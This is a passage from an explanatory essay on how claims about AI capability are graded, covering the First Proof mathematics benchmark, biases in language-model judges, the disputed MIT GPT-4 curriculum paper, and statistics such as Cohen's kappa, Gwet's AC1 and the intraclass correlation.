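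A letter grade also suggests an ordinary exam, where teachers expect a good student to be able to answer most of the questions. The organisers had checked that several AI models could not solve these problems, so seven out of ten is more impressive than a C– implies. The article was more balanced than its headline, calling the models useful but "deeply flawed" assistants.

The claim that "Humans outperform AI" is harder to defend, because no humans took the test. The organisers accepted only problems that their contributors had already solved, so the human score was fixed at ten out of ten before the test began. The contributors had also chosen problems in their own specialities and worked without a deadline, whereas each AI system had 24 hours for all ten problems. The pair behind Problem 6 estimated that it had taken them four to five months, while Problem 7 took its contributors only a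 few hours.

In a fair contest, mathematicians would attempt one another's problems under the same time limit. A specialist in combinatorics might not get far with the stochastic equation in Problem 5. The result shows that the systems could not match ten groups of specialists, each working on a problem it had chosen. Castelvecchi similarly writes in the text that the models fall short of "top mathematicians", but the headline omits "top".

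The article also ranks UCLA's system second and OpenAI's third. The editors judged that each passed five problems and that OpenAI's had one more "essentially flawless" answer than UCLA's. The ranking may reflect the referees' individual recommendations, but a reader would not guess how close the two systems were.

Expectations had influenced reactions to the first round too. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, told Scientific American that colleagues were "in shock" at how well AI had done. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had recently used AI to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős, was "somewhat disappointed". Both were commenting on the same answers, most of which nobody had yet checked properly.

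### Separate scores in the third round

The third round, which tested five systems in early October 2026, answered several of these complaints by changing the grading. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees again worked double blind, but they now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof that copies a paper without credit can therefore score well on correctness and badly on attribution, and readers can decide which score matters to them.

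On 14 October, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. Every problem had at least one correct solution. The referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's answers and four of Astra's. So at least six of ProofCouncil's ten answers were both correct and adequately cited, compared with between one and four of Astra's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

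The organisers also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. But both count as unsolved in the headline count, so Anthropic's Siege, which solved three problems and declined five, gained no advantage there by declining. Not all the systems worked under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and a system called MerLean, which solved four problems, had web search switched on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

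First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in the previous round. OpenAI's model went from five to seven. ProofCouncil solved nine, which implies a previous score of seven, but the editors had passed only six of its answers, so it improved by three if only graded answers count. The organisers may have credited it with the answer lost to the outage. If so, a guess that the second-round report called "plausible" entered the official record four months later.

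The fifth system, Humanize, solved none of the problems. It was built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, or one that anybody can download and run. The announcement's headline correctly attributes this result to the "Open-Weight Entrant", but its conclusion that "open-weight systems are far behind" generalises from one team's attempt with one model. First Proof notes that the same model can perform very differently depending on the software built around it. A second team using Kimi K3 would have made the conclusion much stronger.

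The press also changed its tone. In June it had reported that the humans won, but in October Antipov (2026), in *Поздравляем, ИИ почти догнал математиков. Готовьте кошельки, бесплатный ум закончился*, congratulated readers of a Russian technology site because AI had "almost caught up with mathematicians". Much of that change is justified, since the best score had risen from six to nine. But the problems were new and the scoring had changed, so the difference between the rounds does not measure progress precisely.

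### Testing whether the blinding held

A system's solutions can still have recognizable features after its name is removed. The second-round referees complained about unnatural adverbs, and one cited the phrase "it structurally mandates". None of the solutions to the Möbius problem included a figure, though geometers would expect one. A fault in the Princeton system had also inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some of its outputs. A referee who saw the same statement in two solutions could have guessed that the same system wrote both.

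Such clues would immediately give away the AI's work in a test that mixed it with human proofs. An organiser could ask someone to rewrite every solution in a uniform style, but the rewriter might fix a gap in a proof or introduce one. It is safer to give human authors and AI systems the same template, page limit and rules on figures, though this will not disguise their prose styles.

Specialists pose a different problem, because they know one another's work. The referee who complained that "mine" was missing from the UCLA team's references was evidently Schwartz, who had set the problem. The editors acknowledged that readers could deduce the referee's identity from the review. If the solutions to be graded had included Schwartz's own as a human comparison, he would have recognised it, and so might anyone who had heard him lecture.

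Graders from a neighbouring field are less likely to recognise an author but may miss a subtle error. In the dispute over Aletheia's Problem 8, three of the four specialists accepted the proof, as did two of the three mathematicians with related expertise. The two groups divided similarly, but seven people are too few to show that outsiders judge as well as specialists.

An organiser can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each output after they have submitted their grades. With four systems, random guesses would be right a quarter of the time, or about ten times in 40 independent guesses. The probability of getting 16 or more right by chance is less than 3 per cent, so a result that high would suggest that the graders could identify the systems despite the animal names. The calculation is only approximate when one grader guesses the sources of several solutions to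 the same problem, because those guesses are not independent.

Correct guesses do not always mean that the blinding failed. A referee may attribute an excellent proof to the strongest system because it is excellent, in which case the grade influenced the guess rather than the reverse. Organisers should therefore ask for the reason behind each guess. A guess based on the quality of the proof is harmless, but one based on a recognisable writing style is a warning sign. Organisers can also compare the grades that a solution received from referees who guessed its source correctly with those from referees who did not.

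In a field with only a dozen specialists, some referees will recognise a proof however well the organisers hide its source. First Proof plans a fourth round for January 2027, and its organisers could add a question to the referees' forms asking whether they recognised the proof. This would take almost no effort, and the organisers could then publish the score with and without the grades of referees who did.

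## Using a language model as the grader

Independent experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so many researchers have a language model grade the outputs instead. A language model can score thousands of answers overnight, and it has no professional stake in the result. The grading also looks repeatable, since anyone can send the same answer to the same model again. But people still choose the model and write its instructions, and the model has its own biases.

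The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer and grading instructions, often with a rubric and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. In single grading it scores one answer at a time, and in pairwise grading it picks the better of two. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, took the majority of five verdicts each time. They also ran every pairwise comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the judge's choice changed.

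### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues asked experts to mark 1,200 answers that six language models had given to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. They then had five of the models judge the answers and measured how well their judgments agreed with the experts' using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged pairs of answers without a reference answer, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, kappa fell to 0.16 when the prompt included GPT-4o's own wrong answer as the reference, and rose to 0.83 when the prompt included an expert's answer. A judge without a correct reference is therefore least reliable on questions that are too hard for it, and capability demonstrations often use such questions.

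The reference answer has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. GPT-4o's own answers worked almost as well as human-written ones once experts had verified them. Unverified references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

### A preference for its own answers

The judges in that experiment also marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they weren't given a correct reference answer. This may be partly because a model that makes a mistake when answering a question tends to repeat it when grading.

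*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is not enough, because that answer may be the best. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was about 8 per cent smaller when the judges could see the names. Removing the rubric did not reduce it either.

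Judges may also favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text. All of them favoured their own output, and among models built on Alibaba's Qwen, judges favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own families. One proposed explanation for family preference is that judges give higher scores to text they would have been likely to produce. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this by measuring how much of the preference remains after accounting for each answer's probability under the judging model.

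Naming an author can also change a verdict. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which four language models wrote statements on 24 controversial topics and then rated how far they agreed with them. Across 192,000 assessments, the models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time when the prompt named no author, but agreement fell sharply when it named one. All four, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, gave lower ratings to a text attributed to "a person from China", and most gave slightly lower ratings to one attributed to another AI. The models were rating opinions rather than test answers, so the effect on a proof could be much smaller. Hiding the source is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but the medical study suggests that it won't stop a judge from favouring its own work.

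### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison between automated and expert grading of proofs. Five AI systems attempted 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven language models then graded the same proofs.

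The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 per cent, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, passed 74.1 per cent overall and 38 per cent of the flawed proofs.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2 per cent was the closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes offset one another. It passed 39.6 per cent of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3 per cent of the sound ones, or about 13 undeserved passes and 8 undeserved failures in every hundred proofs. About one verdict in five was wrong, but the pass rate was off by less than five percentage points.

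Researchers also cannot correct a judge by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because experts accept routine steps that a proof leaves out. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were weak, but GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed none, so the pattern probably isn't just due to better proofs containing more formulas.

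When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof, the correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They also found almost no favouritism between related models, with estimated effects between −0.014 and 0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale. That conflicts with the medical study, though the two used different tasks, models and measures. A team therefore can't assume that its own judge is free of this bias because another team's was.

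### Picking a favourable judge

The people who choose a language model as the grader may have a stake in the result, even though the model has none. A developer who wanted a high score on the QEDBench proofs could use Llama 4 Maverick and report 90 per cent, while a critic could use DeepSeek-V3 and report 72 per cent. They could also change the pass mark. Many of the analysis proofs scored around 0.75, meaning they looked sound but contained a subtle, fatal gap. Lowering the pass mark from 0.9 to 0.75 would pass them all.

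The bias is worst when a team sees the scores before choosing a judge. Suppose seven judges are equally good, and their scores for a system scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest score will be about 5.4 points too high on average, and a critic who picks the lowest will get one that is too low by the same amount. Trying seven prompts on one judge can have the same effect. Nobody has to alter a grade, and the team may sincerely believe that it kept the judge that "worked best".

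Rerunning the chosen judge won't expose the problem, because a biased judge can be consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgments. The small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but when given each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased judge. A team could exploit this by always putting its own system's answer in the favoured position. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, a common complaint about earlier judges.

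A judge's good record on another test is also weak evidence. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on a benchmark of human preferences and 20th on one with objectively right or wrong answers.

### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin et al., June 2023) reported that GPT-4 had achieved a "perfect solve rate" on questions from Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The researchers collected 4,550 questions, tested GPT-4 on a sample that excluded questions with images, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers.

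The claim went viral on Twitter, and within two days three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique. At least 10 of the 288 test questions could not be solved from the information given, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023) recounts, so a perfect score should have been impossible. One of these questions asked for a comparison with an earlier problem that was missing from the dataset. Some prompts also contained solved examples almost identical to the question. In another prompt, the exam question and the name of an expert were swapped, so it told GPT-4 "You are", followed by the question, and then asked it to answer the name.

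GPT-4 had the official solutions when it graded. But whenever it marked an answer wrong, the program tried again with a different prompt, and the published code allowed up to 15 graded answers per question. About 16 per cent of the test was multiple choice, where even random guesses would almost always include the right answer within 15 tries. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to pass a wrong answer. If a judge wrongly passes one bad answer in ten, and its errors are independent, a system that is always wrong will still earn a pass within 15 tries 79 per cent of the time.

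The students reran GPT-4 without the worked examples and had people grade the answers. Of the first 96, they judged about 58 per cent correct and 32 per cent incorrect, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. Analytics India Magazine's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives the rerun's score as 62.5 per cent, compared with the 90 per cent claimed in the paper. The students had already publicly criticised the paper, so they had a reason to want a low score. They and their volunteers had not finished checking the grades, but they published the grading spreadsheet and invited corrections.

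Iddo Drori, who had posted the paper, withdrew it on 24 June, citing a lack of permission to release the data. Three MIT professors among the co-authors said that he had posted it without many co-authors' consent and after he had heard of problems that needed correcting. Their statement, quoted by Wccftech (2023), ended with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The evidence didn't support that conclusion, because bad grading of GPT-4's answers doesn't prove that it was incapable. The students more carefully said only that the paper had not established its claim. In 2026 an MIT report found that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments, according to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*.

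### Better judges and better checks

The students had recommended comparing GPT-4's grades with human ones on a random sample, and some benchmark teams now do this routinely. CAREBench uses a panel of three models and reports the panel's agreement with human annotators, a kappa of 0.55 with weighted votes and 0.50 with equal votes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, used alone, was the least stable of the three judges and agreed least with the annotators. But Norman and colleagues complain that many teams still validate a judge only by its raw rate of agreement with people, which doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

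The judges have also improved. On the benchmark with objectively right and wrong answers, GPT-4o, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.31, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 0.88. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 favoured one position more strongly than GPT-4o did.

The case for automated grading is largely that it saves time and money. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a language model as a judge on four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, reducing grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. More elaborate methods, such as splitting up the criteria or having software optimise the prompt, did worse. In several cases the single-rubric judge was at least as accurate as human graders without expertise, while using less than a thousandth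 of the time and money.

That is a good reason to replace untrained graders, but not specialists. The low cost also lets a team run careful checks, such as having a model grade every answer five times in both orders, which few human referees would agree to do.

Experts are also an imperfect standard. Krumdick and colleagues had three experts mark each answer, and all three agreed on only 54 per cent of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14 per cent with no clear consensus, so the model judges' agreement scores come from the answers that were easier to grade and would probably be lower on the full set.

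### Validating a judge

A team should choose its judge, prompt and pass mark on pilot outputs and register them along with the rubric. Recording the model's name doesn't guarantee that the judge will grade the same way later. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a judge identical requests a day apart and found that its rankings agreed at only 0.78, below the 0.99 their preregistered plan required. The test was harsh because many of the candidates were nearly tied. Repeats on the same day agreed no better, and running a model on their own server helped only while the server was lightly loaded. The team should therefore grade the pilot outputs several times to measure this variation, and save every verdict from the real test.

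Before grading, the team should remove names and other clues to the source of each answer. It should preferably use judges from companies with no system in the comparison. In pairwise grading, it should show each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if the two verdicts differ.

Experts should then grade a random sample of answers that were not used to choose the judge or prompt, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the source of the work. The sample needs enough flawed answers to estimate how often the judge passes them. If only 15 of 50 answers are flawed, an estimate of 38 per cent is uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. With 100 flawed answers, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points. The team should report undeserved passes and undeserved failures separately, since they can cancel out in the overall score.

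The same sample can reveal favouritism. Suppose experts' scores average 7 out of 10 for system A and 6 for system B, while the judge's scores average 8 for both. The judge is lenient by one point towards A and two points towards B, which erases A's lead. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a statistical method that separates general leniency from favouritism towards particular systems and estimates the uncertainty in each.

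The team should decide beforehand how much disagreement with the experts would disqualify the judge. If the judge fails and the team switches to another, it needs a new expert-graded sample, because a team that keeps testing judges on the same sample will eventually find one that passes by luck.

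## Measuring agreement between graders

Two graders who score the same outputs, whether experts or language models, will rarely agree on every one. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither grader read the work carefully, because two graders who pass nearly everything will usually give the same verdict.

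Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would match if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. The top of the fraction is the agreement they achieved beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that the bottom is the agreement beyond chance they would have achieved by matching every time.

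### The same 90 per cent

Suppose two graders each mark 100 proofs as pass or fail, and agree on 90 of them. If each passes 50, they would both pass a given proof by chance 25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both fail it another 25 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 50 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. If each passes 90 instead, chance agreement rises to 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

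The drop is easiest to explain by looking at the failed proofs. When each grader fails 50 proofs, 45 of them are the same, but when each fails ten, only five are the same. So if one grader fails a proof, the chance that the other fails it too is 90 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

Real studies can come close to the first case. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether language models warn business users that a correlation may not show cause and effect. Okumura and a language-model judge scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 3 and agreed on 90 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.79.

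Many statisticians call the drop to 0.44 a paradox, and some prefer measures that avoid it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect becomes noticeable once more than about 60 per cent of items belong in one category. The best-known alternative is Gwet's AC1, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two grades and an average pass rate of p, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2 × p × (1 − p), which shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent.

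| Passes by each grader | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90 and 90 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 100 and 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

In the last row, one grader passes all 100 proofs, perhaps without reading them. Kappa is zero because this grader's verdicts don't distinguish sound proofs from unsound ones, yet AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is useful when nearly every output deserves the same grade and we want to know how often a second grader would repeat the verdict. Kappa is better for finding out whether two graders reject the same work.

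A third option, one of the definitions of chance in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, is to assume that random graders toss a fair coin. Chance agreement is then always 50 per cent for pass-or-fail grades, so the middle row would score 0.80. The same 200 grades can produce 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88, and anyone who wants the graders to look reliable can choose the highest. Publishing the counts of joint passes, joint failures and disagreements lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

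The choice of agreement statistic can reverse the ranking of two pairs of graders. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For one disorder, one pair had a higher kappa than another (0.74 versus 0.60) but a lower AC1 (0.82 versus 0.84).

Researchers often translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that these labels do not suit AC1, and that kappas from different studies cannot be reliably compared. For panels with more than two graders or with missing grades, they suggest Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any kind of grade, from pass or fail to a numerical score. However, alpha does not separate systematic bias from random disagreement.

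### A missed threshold

A study should preregister its agreement statistic and the lowest acceptable value, because so much depends on the choice of statistic. Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, did this for a study of whether reorganising a collection of 709 pages would let an AI system answer questions more cheaply without making the answers worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded all 960 answers, and Cochran graded 144 of them without knowing which version of the collection had produced each answer. Both gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities. The preregistration required a kappa of at least 0.60 between the two graders.

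Cochran and GPT-5 gave exactly the same score 68 per cent of the time and differed by more than one point on only about 3 per cent of scores, but kappa was 0.23. On correctness, they matched 85 per cent of the time, but kappa was still only 0.30 because most answers received nearly full marks, the same effect as in the table. On padding and the quality of citations, they matched only about half the time, and Cochran was more lenient on both by roughly half a point out of two.

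AC1 for the same scores was 0.60. Cochran could have switched to AC1 and reported that the graders agreed well enough, but instead reported that the check had failed. After a failure, the plan required revising the rubric or the judge and grading everything again. Cochran disclosed not doing this, arguing that the causes of the disagreement were clear and that regrading could not change the comparison most in doubt. That may be right, but a rule registered in advance is supposed to keep the researcher from making this decision.

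The low kappa weakens the study's main comparison less than one might expect. Both graders, scoring separately, gave answers from the reorganised collection about the same overall rating as those from the original. A grader who is equally generous to both versions raises both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

### Scores on a scale

For numerical scores, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the graders. It is close to 1 when graders score the outputs similarly, and close to 0 when scores depend mostly on who gave them.

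The intraclass correlation has several versions, and the choice between measuring consistency and measuring absolute agreement is particularly important for detecting bias. Suppose an enthusiast gives four essays 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a sceptic gives the same essays 3, 4, 5 and 6. The sceptic's scores are always two points lower, so the consistency version is 1. The absolute agreement version is 0.45, because it counts that gap as disagreement. Readers of a study that reported only consistency could not tell that one grader was so much harsher. Geijer and colleagues therefore insist that researchers say which version they used.

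Another choice is whether to report the reliability of one grader or of a panel's average. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Six senior diabetes clinicians in the UK wrote answers to questions patients might ask about their glucose readings, and a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told who wrote it. Nobody rated their own answers. The reliability of the overall score was 0.27 for one clinician and 0.53 for the average of three.

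The Spearman–Brown formula links the two figures. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.272 and k = 3, this is 0.816 / 1.544, or 0.53. Averaging helps because one clinician's random harshness tends to cancel another's generosity. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take 11 clinicians, or 42 for clinical accuracy, where one clinician's reliability was only 0.087.

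Specialists agreed least about accuracy, probably in part because most answers were fairly accurate and scored 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree about. A figure of 0.27 is also not unusual for experts who judge complicated writing. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers of research proposals, although it also cites studies with much higher figures.

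The clinicians agreed even less within each group of answers than they did overall. Reliability for one clinician was 0.15 among the system's answers and 0.05 among the human ones. Much of the overall 0.27 therefore came from a shared view that the system's answers were better. These averaged 4.37, against 3.58 for the human answers. The clinicians also guessed the source correctly in 81 per cent of ratings. If they recognised the system's style and liked it, they would have agreed with one another whether or not its advice was better. Averaging 432 ratings of each kind removes most of the random error, so the gap is clear, but it would not remove a preference that all the clinicians shared.

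### Experts comparing two pieces of work

In many tests of AI, graders choose the better of two outputs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, used tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing and accounting. Experienced professionals compared unlabelled work from AI systems and a human expert. Pairs of graders agreed 71 per cent of the time, with half an agreement counted when one grader preferred the AI's work and the other called it a tie.

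The 71 per cent agreement figure is not corrected for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply less directly to ordered grades, such as loss, tie and win. But alpha can handle ordered grades, as can a weighted form of kappa that penalises near misses less than large disagreements. If the AI won half the comparisons and nobody declared a tie, graders choosing at random would agree half the time, and 71 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.42.

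Graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak models' work is easier to tell apart from an expert's. But chance agreement also rises when one side usually wins. If two graders each pick the human expert at random 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 68 per cent of comparisons.

Agreement was much lower at first in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge plans for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four assigned to each proposal. When two researchers each preferred one proposal over another, they chose the same one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

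The published benchmark has an estimated human agreement of 77 per cent. To reach this figure, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. They then kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated agreement by checking these choices against scores from researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Baig and colleagues say that a more common method, which uses only comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

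Experts agreed 53 per cent of the time on a set of comparisons that includes many near ties, and 77 per cent of the time when at least one of them found the proposals clearly unequal. The best AI model chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time on the filtered set, which is easier than the set behind the 53 per cent figure. An enthusiast could ignore that difference and claim that AI had overtaken the experts, while a sceptic could cite 77 per cent as if it applied to all proposals. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model can predict that person's taste.

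### Two reliable pairs, 30 points apart

Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability (how consistent the measurements are) from validity (whether they are right). Graders who share a bias can be very consistent and still be wrong.

Suppose two enthusiasts grade 100 outputs. Each passes 70, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 58 per cent, so kappa is 0.76. Two sceptics grade the same outputs. Each passes 40, and they also agree on 90. Chance agreement is 52 per cent, so kappa is 0.79. The enthusiasts would report a success rate of 70 per cent and the sceptics 40 per cent, but both kappas are respectable, so a reader who saw only one pair's result would have no reason to suspect a problem.

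Calculating kappa across the two sides helps, but kappa alone cannot show whether the disagreements all go the same way. If an enthusiast passes every output that a sceptic passes, the two agree on 70 outputs. Chance agreement is 46 per cent, so kappa is 0.44. The two graders in the earlier example, who each passed 90 proofs and disagreed about ten, had the same kappa, but their disagreements were split equally between the two directions. Here the enthusiast passes all 30 of the disputed outputs.

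The difference between sides, which is the supporters' average minus the opponents', shows how much of the graders' disagreement is between supporters and opponents. Here the averages are 70% and 40%, so the difference is 30 percentage points. A study of any disputed claim should report this difference next to its agreement statistic, which shows how much graders disagree overall.

Both sides must grade the same outputs. If the enthusiasts grade one half and the sceptics the other, the enthusiasts may simply have received better work. Some panels try to correct for strict and lenient assessors by adjusting everyone's scores to the same average. *Calibration with confidence* objects that one assessor's set of work may really be better than another's. Worse, on a disputed claim, the adjustment would set the difference between the two sides' average scores to zero, whatever the graders believed.

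Two graders per side are enough for an illustration but too few for a firm conclusion, since some people are strict about everything. Suppose graders' pass rates vary with a standard deviation of ten points for reasons unrelated to the dispute. With two graders on each side, the difference between the sides' average pass rates would also have a standard deviation of ten points by chance alone. A gap of 30 points would still be striking, but chance could easily explain a gap of ten. With ten graders on each side, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 4.5 points.

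The organiser should also list the outputs that the two sides grade differently. If all 30 are correct proofs with missing citations, the two sides disagree about the rubric, and a clearer rule might remove the whole gap. If the 30 have nothing obvious in common, bias becomes a more likely explanation.

### What to do when agreement is low

Adding graders is the simplest remedy. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many are needed, assuming that the extra graders resemble the existing ones and make independent errors. More graders won't correct a bias that they all share. A panel of 50 enthusiasts would estimate the enthusiasts' pass rate of 70 per cent very precisely, but this wouldn't show whether the sceptics were right.

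Clearer criteria help when graders interpret the rules differently. Cochran and GPT-5 graded citations differently because GPT-5 required the cited page to support the exact claim beside it, while Cochran accepted any working, relevant link. GPT-5 also marked down long answers as padded when Cochran considered them thorough. For future studies, Cochran proposes that a citation earn full marks only if the page directly establishes the claim, and that no answer lose points for length alone.

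Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, someone had misread the proposal, and in 6 per cent both researchers found the text confusing. Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered its prompt caused another 5 per cent, and unfamiliarity with earlier work caused 9 per cent. Careful rereading, better instructions and a short reading list could prevent many of these. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21 per cent from different views on how to weigh a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. A stricter rubric could make graders agree on the weights, but only by adopting one side's values.

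When disagreement of that kind remains, an honest report includes the spread of scores. Scores of 7, 7 and 7 have the same average as scores of 4, 7 and 10, but in the second set the graders disagree about how good the work is. Publishing every grader's score is easy and lets readers see whether one person is responsible for the result.

Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping the outputs that graders disagree about, as the TASTE benchmark does. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs dependable answers, but risky for a demonstration of what AI can do. Graders' wishes have the most influence on ambiguous work, so a test without ambiguous outputs would make motivated grading look rarer than it is. Researchers who drop outputs should report how many they dropped and the agreement before and after.

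### Scoring before discussion

Agreement statistics assume that graders reached their verdicts separately. If they talk first, their grades may match without being any more accurate. Suppose three clinicians, each with a reliability of 0.27, meet and two adopt the third's scores. They now agree perfectly, but their average is still one clinician's opinion, with a reliability of 0.27. The average of three separate opinions would have had a reliability of 0.53.

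Research funding panels often discuss proposals before giving final scores. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* notes that the assigned reviewers' scores generally move closer together after discussion. According to earlier studies described in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, discussion reduces disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable.

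Discussion can still be useful, since it lets someone point out a misread sentence or a hidden error. To find out whether it has improved the grades, researchers need to compare them with grades from people who took no part in the discussion. Baig and colleagues did this by splitting each group of four researchers into two pairs. Across all preferences, agreement with the other pair went from 53 per cent before discussion to 49 per cent after it, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 per cent.

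Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information when combined with a filter for confidence. The evidence is thin, because each of those percentages rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, and the researchers could change their confidence as well as their scores. Someone who became less sure after hearing an objection would drop out of the strong-confidence group, which could raise agreement within that group even if nobody's judgment had improved.

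A panel can keep the benefits of discussion by holding it after the first scores are in. Each grader submits a score and a reason without seeing anyone else's, much as First Proof's referees had to reach their own verdicts. The organiser saves these scores and uses them to calculate agreement and the difference between sides. The graders then discuss the outputs that divided them and may revise their scores, giving a reason for each change. Readers can then check the false step that a sceptic found and that led an enthusiast to lower a score, or see that everyone moved towards the most senior person's score without giving a reason.

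## Settling disputes with opponents and outside judges

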